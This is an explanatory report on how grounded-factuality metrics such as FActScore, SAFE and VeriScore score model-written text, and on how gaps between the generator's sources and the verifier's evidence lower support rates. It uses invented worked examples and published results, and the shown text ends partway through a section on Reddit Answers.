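# Information asymmetry between generator and evaluator in grounded-factuality evaluation

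## What does a grounded-factuality score measure?

Grounded-factuality evaluation automatically scores text written by language models, such as biographies, summaries, research reports and long answers to questions. A single page can contain dozens of separate facts, some right and some wrong, so a program splits the text into short statements, looks up evidence for each one and calculates the percentage that the evidence supports. "Grounded" means that each judgement should rest on the evidence rather than on the evaluator's prior knowledge. Developers use the score to compare models, and some also use it as a reward in training.

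In this report, the generator is the model, system or person that wrote the text. The verifier, which many papers call the evaluator, is the model, pipeline or person that decides whether each statement has support. An atomic claim is a short statement containing one checkable piece of information. The evidence set is the material the verifier reads when judging a claim. The support rate, which many papers call factual precision, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims.

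### One biography through the pipeline

The person and the text in this example are invented. A model receives a request for a biography of the engineer Marta Ilves and writes:

> Marta Ilves grew up in Tartu and trained as a civil engineer. She designed the Kivi footbridge, which opened in 1968, and won a national engineering prize in 1974. Her work still inspires young engineers.

A language model first rewrites these sentences as six atomic claims, replacing "she" and "her" with the name so that each claim can stand alone. The pipeline then searches a chosen collection for passages relevant to each claim. Suppose it finds one encyclopedia article about Ilves. The verifier, usually another language model, reads each claim alongside the article and returns a verdict.

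| Atomic claim | What the article contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Ilves grew up in Tartu. | The same statement | Supported |
| Marta Ilves trained as a civil engineer. | The same statement | Supported |
| Marta Ilves designed the Kivi footbridge. | The same statement | Supported |
| The Kivi footbridge opened in 1968. | An opening date of 1969 | Refuted |
| Marta Ilves won a national engineering prize in 1974. | No mention of a prize | Insufficient |
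| Marta Ilves's work still inspires young engineers. | Nothing on the subject | Insufficient |

The evidence supports three of the six claims, so the support rate is 50%. "Insufficient" means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim. A pipeline with only two verdicts would label the last three rows unsupported and get the same 50%.

The score depends partly on how the model splits the biography into claims. If the model had split the prize into two claims, that Ilves won it and that she won it in 1974, the score would have dropped to three in seven without any change to the biography. Real pipelines vary in this way. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with the same tool and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

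### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The pipeline took its present form in 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, introduced the metric of that name. Let $y$ be a text, $A_y$ the list of atomic claims in it and $C$ a chosen knowledge source. The score of the text is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if $C$ supports the claim and 0 if it does not. This is the share of atomic claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that the model answers. Refusals drop out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions or by writing less. Min and colleagues point this out themselves, and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the score.

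$C$, the source used to check claims, matters most for what follows. Min and colleagues ask whether a particular source supports each claim, whereas earlier work often treated factual precision as agreement with a single global truth. They leave the user to choose a trustworthy source. They used English Wikipedia and biography writing because the formula needs a source that does not contradict itself and claims whose support is not debatable. The formula also gives every claim the same weight.

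Human annotators then checked biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so the team also built an automatic verifier. Their tests of it show why these pipelines use retrieval. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory alone, it estimated their score at 90.1%, far above the human figure of 58.3%. When it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%.

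SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search as the source of evidence. Its language-model agent splits a response into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, discards those irrelevant to the prompt, and sends search queries for the rest. *ElementCheck* (2026), which uses SAFE as a baseline, describes the last step as judging whether the retrieved results support or refute each fact. Search lets the method cover subjects without a Wikipedia page, but it also makes the evidence set $C$ less definite, because $C$ is now whatever the search engine returns for a given query on a given day.

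*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept Google Search but changed which claims are checked and what the metric outputs. Song and colleagues object that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions, metaphors and hypothetical examples, and then penalise the generator when no evidence is found for them. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. This rule removes the claim about inspiring young engineers from the Ilves example, which raises the support rate from three in six to three in five.

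VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. The verifier labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but the scoring counts the last two as unsupported because annotators who labelled 320 claims found only nine that the search results contradicted.

VeriScore also borrows SAFE's correction for short answers. The published score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the support rate, $S/T$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of extracted claims. Recall is $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer, typically the median number of claims that the compared models produce.

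All three methods are still in everyday use at the end of 2026, with newer language models inside them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric and runs it on GPT-5. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore in October 2026 to compare five ways of training models to be more factual, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore side by side. Projects differ most freely in the evidence they use. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, keeps the pipeline but replaces both Wikipedia and open web search with a curated list of 133 web domains, partly because Wikipedia has no article on 43% of its subjects. In *UFO* (2024), Huang, Dou and colleagues make the evidence source interchangeable, with four possible kinds: evidence written by people, reference documents, search results, and the knowledge stored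 in a language model. Their verifier tries these in a set order until one yields an answer.

### Truth, faithfulness and citation support

A support rate measures the share of claims in a text that a particular evidence set supports. Readers tend to mistake it for the share of claims that are true. When a system prints citations, one can also ask whether the source it cites for a claim supports that claim.

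The claim that the Kivi footbridge opened in 1968 shows how all of these can differ. Suppose, extending the invented story, that the town's records show the bridge did open in 1968, and the encyclopedia's 1969 is a misprint. Suppose also that the generator cited a newspaper obituary of Ilves, which covers her career and her prize but doesn't give the bridge's opening date. The claim is then true, but it contradicts the encyclopedia, and the cited source neither supports nor contradicts it. A pipeline that checks the claim against the encyclopedia marks it as an error, and one that checks it against the cited source marks it as a bad citation, but neither determines when the bridge opened.

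A text is factual if it agrees with the facts, and faithful if it agrees with a specified source, whether or not that source is right. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for summaries: a summary is faithful only if the source document entails it, but it counts as factual as long as world knowledge supports it. A summary that repeats its document's mistake is therefore faithful but false. By these definitions, FActScore tests faithfulness to $C$, despite its name, and the generator may never have read $C$. It approximates a test of factuality only when $C$ is accurate and nearly complete.

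*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) made citation support a separate target of evaluation. It defined citation recall as the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision as the share of citations that support their statement. Human annotators applied both measures to four commercial generative search engines. On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The failures can be small and easy to miss. In an example from *Nomad* (2026), a sentence claims that revenue grew 15% but cites a page that reports 15% growth in users.

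Checking whether a cited source supports a claim does not establish whether the claim is true. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation if the cited document is itself wrong. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, used a language model to check claims in the body of about 1,500 Wikipedia biographies against the publicly available sources cited for them. About 27% of the claims had no support in those sources. Many of the articles rely heavily on books and paywalled articles, which Walden and colleagues regard as legitimate sources but could not check at scale, so the figure is not an error rate for Wikipedia.

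The presence of a citation is weak evidence that a sentence is factually supported. In the PerplexityAI biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and on 37.6% of those it did not.

Papers use "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, so to know what a published score measures, one has to check which text the verifier compared with the claim. *Nomad* uses "factuality" to mean that the cited source supports the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls the same relation "faithfulness" and warns that a system can score high on it while citing the wrong sources. Wallat and colleagues reserve "citation faithfulness" for whether the model used the cited document to produce the statement, or added the citation afterwards to fit what it had learned in training.

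### Two sets of material

Every grounded-factuality score involves two bodies of material. The first is what the generator used, which may be documents in its prompt, pages it retrieved, an archive, or the traces that its training data left in the model. The second is the evidence set. The formula does not require the two to match, and they can be related in three ways.

The generator and verifier have shared sources when both rely on the same material. This is usual in evaluations of summaries, where the summariser and the verifier both read the document. Their sources are disjoint when, for example, a biographer works from private letters and the verifier reads only an encyclopedia. In most evaluations of language models, the sources partly overlap. A model that writes a biography from memory has probably seen the relevant Wikipedia article in training, but also many pages that the verifier's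 search will never return. There is information asymmetry wherever the generator drew on material that is missing from the evidence set. If the generator in the Ilves example learned of the prize from the obituary, its claim about the prize lowers the score because of this asymmetry, even though the claim is true and well sourced.

The overlap between the generator's material and the evaluator's affects how to interpret a single text's score. When two systems are compared, this overlap is a confound and can determine which one scores higher. A confound is a third factor that varies with the thing under study and independently affects the outcome. For example, if a hospital gives a new drug mostly to young patients and the old drug mostly to elderly ones, age is a confound, and the new drug will look better even when the two work equally well.

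Support rates also depend on how much a model's sources overlap with the verifier's. In a hypothetical example, two models, North and South, each write 100 claims, of which 90 are true. North draws on the encyclopedia that the verifier uses, while South draws on a newspaper archive that the verifier cannot access. The verifier finds support for 88 of North's claims and 60 of South's. A leaderboard would put North 28 points ahead, entirely because of the difference in their sources.

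Published comparisons rarely separate factual accuracy from access to the evaluator's source. In the first FActScore results, PerplexityAI led ChatGPT by 13 points. PerplexityAI could search the web, including Wikipedia, which the annotators used to judge every claim. Min and colleagues remark that it should have reached a perfect score if it had copied the right Wikipedia page. Some of the lead surely reflects better facts, since a system that can look up information invents less of it. Some may reflect text that was closer to the annotators' source, and the scores alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

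The choice of sources is part of how a system works, and good sources make text more accurate. Overlap between the generator's sources and the evaluator's should therefore be left in when the goal is to find which system writes biographies that a reader can check against Wikipedia. It becomes a confound when the question is which system gets more facts right, because it can change the score without any change in accuracy.

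## Why is a true claim scored as unsupported when the verifier lacks its source?

If the source of a true claim is missing from the evidence set, and nothing else there states the same fact, "insufficient" is the correct verdict, as it was for the claim about Marta Ilves's engineering prize. A better language model would return the same verdict.

### The support rate of a perfect reader

Let $p$ be the share of a generator's claims that are true. Coverage, $c$, is the probability that the evidence set contains what a verifier needs to support a claim, given that the claim is true. False support, $f$, is the probability that the evidence set supports a claim, given that the claim is false. False support arises when the evidence contains errors. If an encyclopedia misprints a bridge's opening date as 1969, a generator that writes 1969 gets credit for a false claim.

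Suppose the verifier reads perfectly, so that it marks a claim as supported exactly when the evidence supports it. True claims then contribute $pc$ to the support rate and false claims contribute $(1-p)f$. The support rate is

$$S = pc + (1-p)f.$$

This example uses invented numbers for two generators that, like North and South in the earlier example, are equally accurate. For both, 90% of claims are true and false support is 0.02. Coverage is 0.95 for the generator that shares the verifier's source and 0.60 for the one that works from an archive. The verdicts per 100 claims are as follows.

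| | Coverage 0.95 | Coverage 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 85.5 | 54.0 |
| True and unsupported | 4.5 | 36.0 |
| False and supported | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False and unsupported | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Support rate | 85.7% | 54.2% |

When $p$ and $f$ are the same for both generators, the gap between their scores is $p$ times the difference in coverage, here 0.90 × 0.35, or 31.5 points. The generator with better coverage could get 44% of its claims wrong and still tie with the archive user, who would score only 60% even with no errors.

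Low coverage also makes real improvement look smaller. If each generator halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, the support rate rises by 4.7 points at a coverage of 0.95 but by only 2.9 points at 0.60. A developer who tunes a model using the score at 0.60 coverage would see less than two thirds of the gain measured at 0.95.

Coverage depends on which claims the generator makes as well as on the evidence set. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey ways of telling how complete a database of facts is. Their running example is a small database that lists two awards for Marie Curie. If she received 37 in all, as they suppose, the database holds about 5% of her awards. That percentage, which they call recall, depends only on the database and the world. But if the database is the evidence set, a biographer who mentions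 only the two listed awards has a coverage of 1 on this subject, while a more thorough biographer who correctly names all 37 scores worse, with a coverage of about 0.05.

### How many unsupported claims are true?

In the table above, 31% of the first generator's unsupported claims are true, compared with 79% of the second's. This share is $p(1-c)/(1-S)$, which depends on the generator's accuracy as much as on coverage. In another invented example, coverage is 0.80 and false support is 0.02. About 5% of unsupported claims are then true if the generator is right 20% of the time, and about 80% are true if it is right 95% of the time.

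The best-known check on this problem comes from Min and colleagues, who worried that Wikipedia might have too little information about obscure people. They took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all from ChatGPT's biographies of rare or very rare people, and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which appeared on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about people.

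The 10% figure comes from a sample of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A bigger problem is that it describes the ChatGPT of 2023, whose FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became rarer. If a model invents most of what it writes about obscure people, most of its unsupported claims will be false, however incomplete the evidence is. The same check on a more accurate model could find that most of its unsupported claims are true. The 10% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to newer models as a fixed error rate of Wikipedia-based scoring.

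### When silence counts against a claim

When the evidence doesn't address a claim, a verifier with three verdicts has to label the claim either "refuted" or "insufficient", a distinction that pipelines with two verdicts, such as FActScore's, don't make.

Database researchers have long had two conventions for statements missing from a database. The closed-world assumption treats them as false, while the open-world assumption treats their truth as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues find both too extreme for general use, because the open-world rule never allows the answer "no" and the closed-world rule gives it far too often. The compromise is to treat some parts of a database as closed and leave the rest open. If the list of people whom Marie Curie advised is complete, then she did not advise anyone missing from it. Some sources mark complete lists themselves, as the film database IMDb can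 do for cast lists.

The annotators who labelled FActScore's biographies had no such flags. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies into seven categories, and their error analysis shows that annotators drew both good and bad conclusions when the source did not mention something.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence contradicts a name, number or date | 10 | The text made Eric Hacker Pitcher of the Year; Wikipedia has Pitcher of the Week |
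| One sentence contradicts the claim in some other way | 3 | The text called a film successful; Wikipedia calls it a commercial failure |
| Page-level contradiction | 7 | The text put Julia Faye in *Cleopatra* (1934); neither page mentions the other |
| Subjective claim | 5 | The text repeated a journalist's praise of an actor |
| Irrelevant claim | 1 | The text remarked that little is known about the subject |
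| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | A table gives one award for a film, and the prose gives several |
| Annotation error | 3 | The text put Zamfir Arbore on the staff of *Românul*; only the *Românul* page mentions it |

"Page-level contradiction" is an inference from absence. Min and colleagues use it for errors that show up only after reading the entire page, often because Wikipedia doesn't mention a fact that it "should have" mentioned if true. The inference is strong for Julia Faye, because biographies of film actors usually include a filmography, pages about films include a cast list, and neither contained the claimed fact. (Faye had stopped making films for a few years in the early 1930s.) It is not proof, though, since actors of that period often played small parts without a credit, as Faye did several times.

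Another example in the same category is much weaker. PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, and his page doesn't mention it. But nobody compiles a complete list of an actor's donations, and an encyclopedia editor could easily leave them out, so "insufficient" would have been the safer verdict.

The annotation errors have a different cause. Wikipedia did contain the fact about Zamfir Arbore, but on a page other than his own, and the annotators had read too little of Wikipedia to find it. Min and colleagues report that annotators typically made this sort of mistake when the subject's page omitted the information. The same problem appeared where two annotators disagreed about a fact. About a fifth of those disagreements were plain mistakes. Min and colleagues give the example of the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which was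 missed even though it appears in a squad table on the England team's page.

Philosophers have worked out conditions that separate these cases. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on an account by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. On this account, a person can reasonably conclude that something did not happen from the fact that they have not heard of it, provided that

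- they rely on a source that keeps track of such things and makes what it finds available,
- enough time has passed for the news to come out,
- the source has in fact been silent, and
- they would have noticed if it had not been.

As a column in the Illinois Times explains, a sports fan who has seen no news of a trade can assume that the team still has its star player, because reporters would cover a trade at once. The columnist's friend used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply. He thought he would have heard about it by now. It had fallen, but the news had barely covered it.

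For a verifier, the first condition is that the page would have recorded the fact, and the third is that the search would have found the right passage. The charity claim fails the first condition. The claim about Arbore fails the third, because the annotator didn't find the fact on one page and concluded that it was missing from the whole encyclopedia.

These conditions are hard to meet. With $p = 0.90$ and $f = 0.02$, as in the worked example, the formula gives an unsupported claim a 69% chance of being false at a coverage of 0.95, but only a 21% chance at 0.60. For an unsupported claim to be 95% likely to be false, coverage would have to be about 0.994. A complete cast list or a full list of Nobel laureates can provide that, but an ordinary encyclopedia article can't cover that much of everything its subject ever did.

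A "refuted" verdict is also safe, even without a complete list, when an attribute can have only one value. A person has one birthplace, so a page that gives it is complete on that point, and any other birthplace is wrong. But a page that lists some of a person's awards, jobs, friendships or influences may omit others. Razniewski and colleagues describe a shortcut that assumes that if a database lists one value for an attribute, it lists them all. This assumption often holds in practice and works very well for attributes such as birthplace and nationality. Marriages remained hard even for a method that combined several clues, because a record of one husband doesn't show whether there was a second.

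### LLMpedia's results by depth

*LLMpedia* is a large test of what happens as evidence becomes scarcer. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects. It then wrote articles on those subjects, and so on until there were about a million articles. A subject's hop is the number of links between it and Bush, and subjects at higher hops tend to be more obscure.

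For each sampled article, another language model extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the full Wikipedia article on the same subject. The percentages exclude subjects without a Wikipedia article.

| Hop | Subjects found on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
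| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The support rate falls by 38 points from hop 1 to hop 6, and the "insufficient" share rises by almost as much. The refuted share never rises above 2%. Hop 1 contains only ten articles, so its 2.0% refuted share is about two claims, and the steady drop in support of nearly 29 points between hops 2 and 6 is more reliable than the full 38-point drop.

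*LLMpedia* calls this "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". On this reading, the model is about as accurate on obscure subjects as on famous ones, but Wikipedia covers less of the model's knowledge as subjects become more obscure. In the formula, $p$ stays constant and $c$ falls. For example, if 96% of the claims were true for both famous and obscure subjects, and false support were zero, coverage would have to drop from 0.98 to 0.58.

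The share of subjects with a Wikipedia article falls from 100% to 51% over the same range, which is consistent with this explanation. This evidence is indirect, though, because the percentages exclude subjects without articles. The explanation also requires the remaining articles to be less detailed for obscure subjects, which seems likely. Some of the missing support may also be on other Wikipedia pages, as it was for Zamfir Arbore, since the verifier read only the page about the subject.

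### The objection: silent evidence cannot expose falsehoods either

If a page has too little detail to confirm true claims, it also has too little to contradict false ones, so the low share of refuted claims would be weak evidence of how many claims are false.

Let $r$ be the probability that the evidence contradicts a false claim. If the evidence never contradicts a true claim, the refuted share is $(1-p)r$. Two hypothetical scenarios, in which the evidence never supports a false claim, produce exactly the verdicts seen at hop 6.

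| | Accurate model, thin evidence | Weaker model, thicker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True claims ($p$) | 96% | 70% |
| Coverage ($c$) | 0.583 | 0.80 |
| Chance of contradicting a false claim ($r$) | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Supported | 56% | 56% |
| Refuted | 1% | 1% |
| Insufficient | 43% | 43% |

The verdicts alone are consistent with anywhere from 56% to 99% of the claims being true, so they are not enough to tell a model that gets 4% of its claims wrong from one that gets 30% wrong. Where the true share falls in that range depends on $r$, the fraction of false claims that Wikipedia contradicts. For even half of the insufficient claims at hop 6 to be false, $r$ would have to be below 5%.

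The closest measurement of whether that is plausible comes from human misinformation. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 false or mostly false claims that professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Snopes had examined. They set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images or scam websites, and studied how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75. They found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 of those cases.

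One of the claims was that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. There was no document stating that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody has a reason to write one before the rumour starts. The fact-checkers had to dispute the premise that the vaccines used an oil harvested from sharks.

If Wikipedia contradicted gpt-5-mini's false claims at the same rate, about 27%, the 1% refuted at hop 6 would imply that just under 4% of all claims were false. That would support *LLMpedia*'s reading. But the actual rate could be lower, because fact-checkers search widely and talk to experts, while this verifier read one page. It could also be higher, because misinformation thrives where credible information is missing, while many of a language model's errors are wrong dates and places that an encyclopedia can easily correct.

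A Wikipedia article that gives a birth year contradicts any claim with a different one, so the low refuted share is fairly good evidence that gpt-5-mini seldom gets such details wrong when Wikipedia has them. An invented award or friendship, however, usually contradicts nothing on the page. If the model's errors on obscure subjects are mostly of this kind, they will be among the claims labeled insufficient.

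*LLMpedia*'s rules for the verifier also favor "insufficient" verdicts. The instructions allow "refuted" only when the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with the claim, and they require "insufficient" when the evidence does not address the claim. A further check changed "refuted" to "insufficient" if the verifier's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. This is a sensible precaution, since a careless verifier would otherwise count gaps in Wikipedia as model errors. Even with it, a human annotator agreed with only 82% of a sample of "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia, against 94% of the "insufficient" ones. However, the refuted share leaves out falsehoods that a complete list would expose. Under these rules, the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* would count as insufficient.

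*LLMpedia*'s explanation is probably right for much of the fall in support. But it goes too far in treating the flat refuted share as evidence that accuracy held steady, because that share would also stay flat if false claims became more common but harder to contradict. To find out whether accuracy held steady, someone would have to check a sample of the insufficient claims at each depth against sources beyond Wikipedia, as Min and colleagues did for their 30 claims.

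The professional fact-checkers could use a claim's source, which *LLMpedia*'s verifier lacked. In 49 of the 75 cases that Glockner and colleagues studied, they refuted the claim by working out where it had come from. One claim held that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash-app accounts in 2022. The tax legislation behind it neither supported nor specifically refuted the claim, and was useful as evidence only because the fact-checkers knew that the claim was based on it. Only 5 of the 75 claims were rejected simply because no trusted source supported them.

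## How does a source end up out of the verifier's reach?

A source can be missing because nobody wrote the page, a paywall hides it or the search engine overlooks it. Each of these lowers coverage and has the same effect on the support rate, but the remedies differ. A larger corpus doesn't help if the search is poor, and a hospital's files stay out of reach however good the search is. Seven causes are common, and each leaves a different trace.

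### The corpus omits the subject

Wikipedia's language editions differ widely in size, so the same biography can be easy to check in one language and nearly impossible in another. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Annotators checked claims from 32 biographies per language separately against that language's Wikipedia, English Wikipedia and the internet. Vu and colleagues treated the internet verdicts as correct and measured how often each Wikipedia led to the same verdict.

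Verdicts based on Bengali Wikipedia were much less accurate than those based on English Wikipedia for every group of people, whether famous or obscure, local or international. But for well-known local figures, the Spanish and Arabic editions led to more accurate verdicts than the English one. English Wikipedia also led to less accurate verdicts for Bengali local figures than for international ones.

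To recognise this cause, an evaluator can look up the subject by title, including other spellings of the name. If there is no page, the corpus probably has a gap. If the page exists but is short, the evaluator can check a sample of the "insufficient" claims against a wider source, starting with the rest of the same corpus. When Vu and colleagues' annotators could use a whole Wikipedia edition instead of only the subject's own page, scores rose by about three points on average.

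### The page exists but retrieval misses it

A verifier usually reads only a few passages, so it depends on a search program to choose the right ones. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of failed searches. One claim says that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth, but the scientific abstract uses "suppresses", so a search that matches words misses the decisive sentence. Another claim, that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average, needs two Wikipedia passages, and the search returns only one.

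Vu and colleagues ran a test that separates poor retrieval from poor coverage. They translated English claims and the English source text into eight other languages, so every version of the corpus contained the same information. A multilingual search model then picked five passages per claim. Those five included the original FActScore retriever's top passage 85.8% of the time in English but only 51.8% in Bengali. Missing articles can't explain the drop, though translation errors may explain part of it.

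Usmanova and colleagues measured how much retrieval matters to a strong verifier. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each claim in the same prompt with no evidence, with retrieved passages, or with "gold" evidence that human annotators had attached to the claim. They retrieved the passages with TF-IDF, which ranks text by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

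| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy on 63 AVeriTeC claims | Accuracy on 55 ClimateCheck claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged 55 of the 63 claims correctly with gold evidence and only 24 with retrieved passages. Since the model and prompt stayed the same, the gap comes from the evidence.

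The high accuracy without evidence, 81.0%, is harder to interpret. The model must have relied on its memory or on clues in the wording of the claims, and it may have seen some of the published fact-checks in training, so none of those verdicts were grounded. If it answered "insufficient" when the retrieved passages were off topic, it was following the rules of grounded verification, even though the benchmark counted the answer as wrong.

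The size of the drop also depends on the model and the search method. On the full AVeriTeC test set, using a different word-matching search, two older Llama models scored 7 and 22 points higher with retrieved passages than with none. Letting Claude ask for a second search raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC slightly, to 47.6%, but lowered it on ClimateCheck, to 56.4%. Claude asked for a second search on 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims.

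### Where the evidence gets lost

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed annotator-selected evidence through each stage of a fact-checking pipeline. They checked 293 claims twice with the same small language model. The pipeline first searched small stores that held only evidence selected by annotators, then full stores. For claims from the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 benchmarks, the full store held 5.4 million Wikipedia pages, and for the AVeriTeC claims it held 72,768 archived web documents. Each search could return up to 40 passages, but the verifier read at most eight of them.

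With the small stores, the verifier received all the annotated evidence for 127 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any, and for 99 of 100 AVeriTeC claims. The full stores, searched by both matching words and similarity of meaning, gave these results.

| Number of claims, full stores | Wikipedia | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators cited evidence | 128 | 99 |
| The store contains all of it | 128 | 39 |
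| The search finds all of it | 111 | 9 |
| The verifier receives all of it | 109 | 6 |

The Wikipedia losses all happened during search and selection, so better retrieval could in principle recover them. But for 60 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims, at least one cited page was missing from the archive before the search began. The AVeriTeC figures count pages, while the Wikipedia figures count sentences, so a claim can fail the AVeriTeC test even if another page states the same fact, or pass it even if the search returned the wrong part of the right page.

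Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the pipeline moved to the full stores, but missing evidence doesn't explain the whole drop. On the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the verifier got 101 right with either kind of store. The losses came from the 65 claims that annotators had marked as lacking evidence, where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The small stores often had nothing about these subjects, which made "insufficient" an easy answer. The full Wikipedia had plenty of related text, and the verifier usually labelled the claim supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, since annotators can overlook a passage, as they did with Zamfir Arbore.

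On AVeriTeC, where much more evidence went missing, the verifier refuted 42 of 66 false claims with the small stores but only 20 with the full stores. Part of that drop may come from the form of the evidence, because the small stores held the annotators' short answers and the full stores held raw web pages.

Retrieval has failed when a decisive passage is in the corpus but not among the passages the verifier read. An "insufficient" verdict alone doesn't show that this happened. With the small stores, the pipeline wrongly returned that verdict for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, but the verifier had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. It reached no decision on 15 of the 33, and an automatic rule overrode its decision on the other 18.

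### The page is closed, changed or gone

A pipeline can identify the exact page it needs and still fail to read it. The page may require a subscription, block automated visitors, change from day to day, or no longer exist. Books and paywalled articles were the main obstacle for Walden and colleagues when they checked Wikipedia's citations.

A source the verifier can't reach can change a score a great deal. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial research agents write reports on listed companies, using the formats of two professional research firms. A language model then compared each claim with the page cited for it. They put claims in a separate category if the links were too generic, led to changing content or didn't open.

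| Claims by Google's Gemini agent | First firm's format | Second firm's format |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited page | 69.6% | 45.0% |
| Not found in the cited page | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Link unusable for checking | 13.1% | 43.3% |

The agent's support rate fell by almost 25 points between the two formats, entirely because of links that the verifier couldn't use. The share of claims missing from their cited pages also fell, so the drop doesn't show that the agent became less reliable. For OpenAI's agent, only 2.9% and 6.1% of claims had unusable links.

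The server's response often identifies why a page couldn't be fetched. Code 403 means the server refused the request, and 404 means it has no page at that address. Paywalls are easier to miss, because many return the code for success along with a subscription form and the first few lines of the article. Very short text or a login prompt is a warning sign. A person can open the link in an ordinary browser to check whether the site only blocks robots. The page may also have changed since the claim was written. This is common with live share prices, where a correct figure can disagree with the same page an hour later. An archived copy from around the time of writing may still contain the claim.

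### The material is private

Doctors write from patient records, employees from company files and biographers from interviews. A verifier that searches the web usually can't find any of these.

Financial analysts also use private material, such as proprietary data, and their reports often have no citations. Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on claims in one firm's human-written reports. The model could not verify 19.4% of the claims and marked 4.7% as errors. Some of the supposed errors came from rounding or from sources that disagreed. The unverified claims may not all come from private material, since the search could have missed public evidence.

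When a source is private, someone can usually name the document and the person or organisation that holds it, even though a public search won't find it. The holder can then confirm that the document exists, and perhaps check the claim against it, without publishing it. If nobody can say where the information came from, we can only guess that the source is private.

### The generator retrieved a source but didn't show it

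Systems that search before they answer often read more than they cite. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, which finds discussions on the website Reddit and combines them into one response. They split a sample of its answers into atomic claims and checked 2,000 of them against three tiers of evidence:

- comments that the answer quoted,
- comments that it listed as sources but didn't quote, and
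- the eight unshown comments from the retrieved discussions that were closest in meaning to the claim.

A verifier limited to the quoted comments will count a claim as unsupported if the only comment supporting it was not shown. The second tier adds little here, because Reddit Answers quoted about 97% of the comments it listed.

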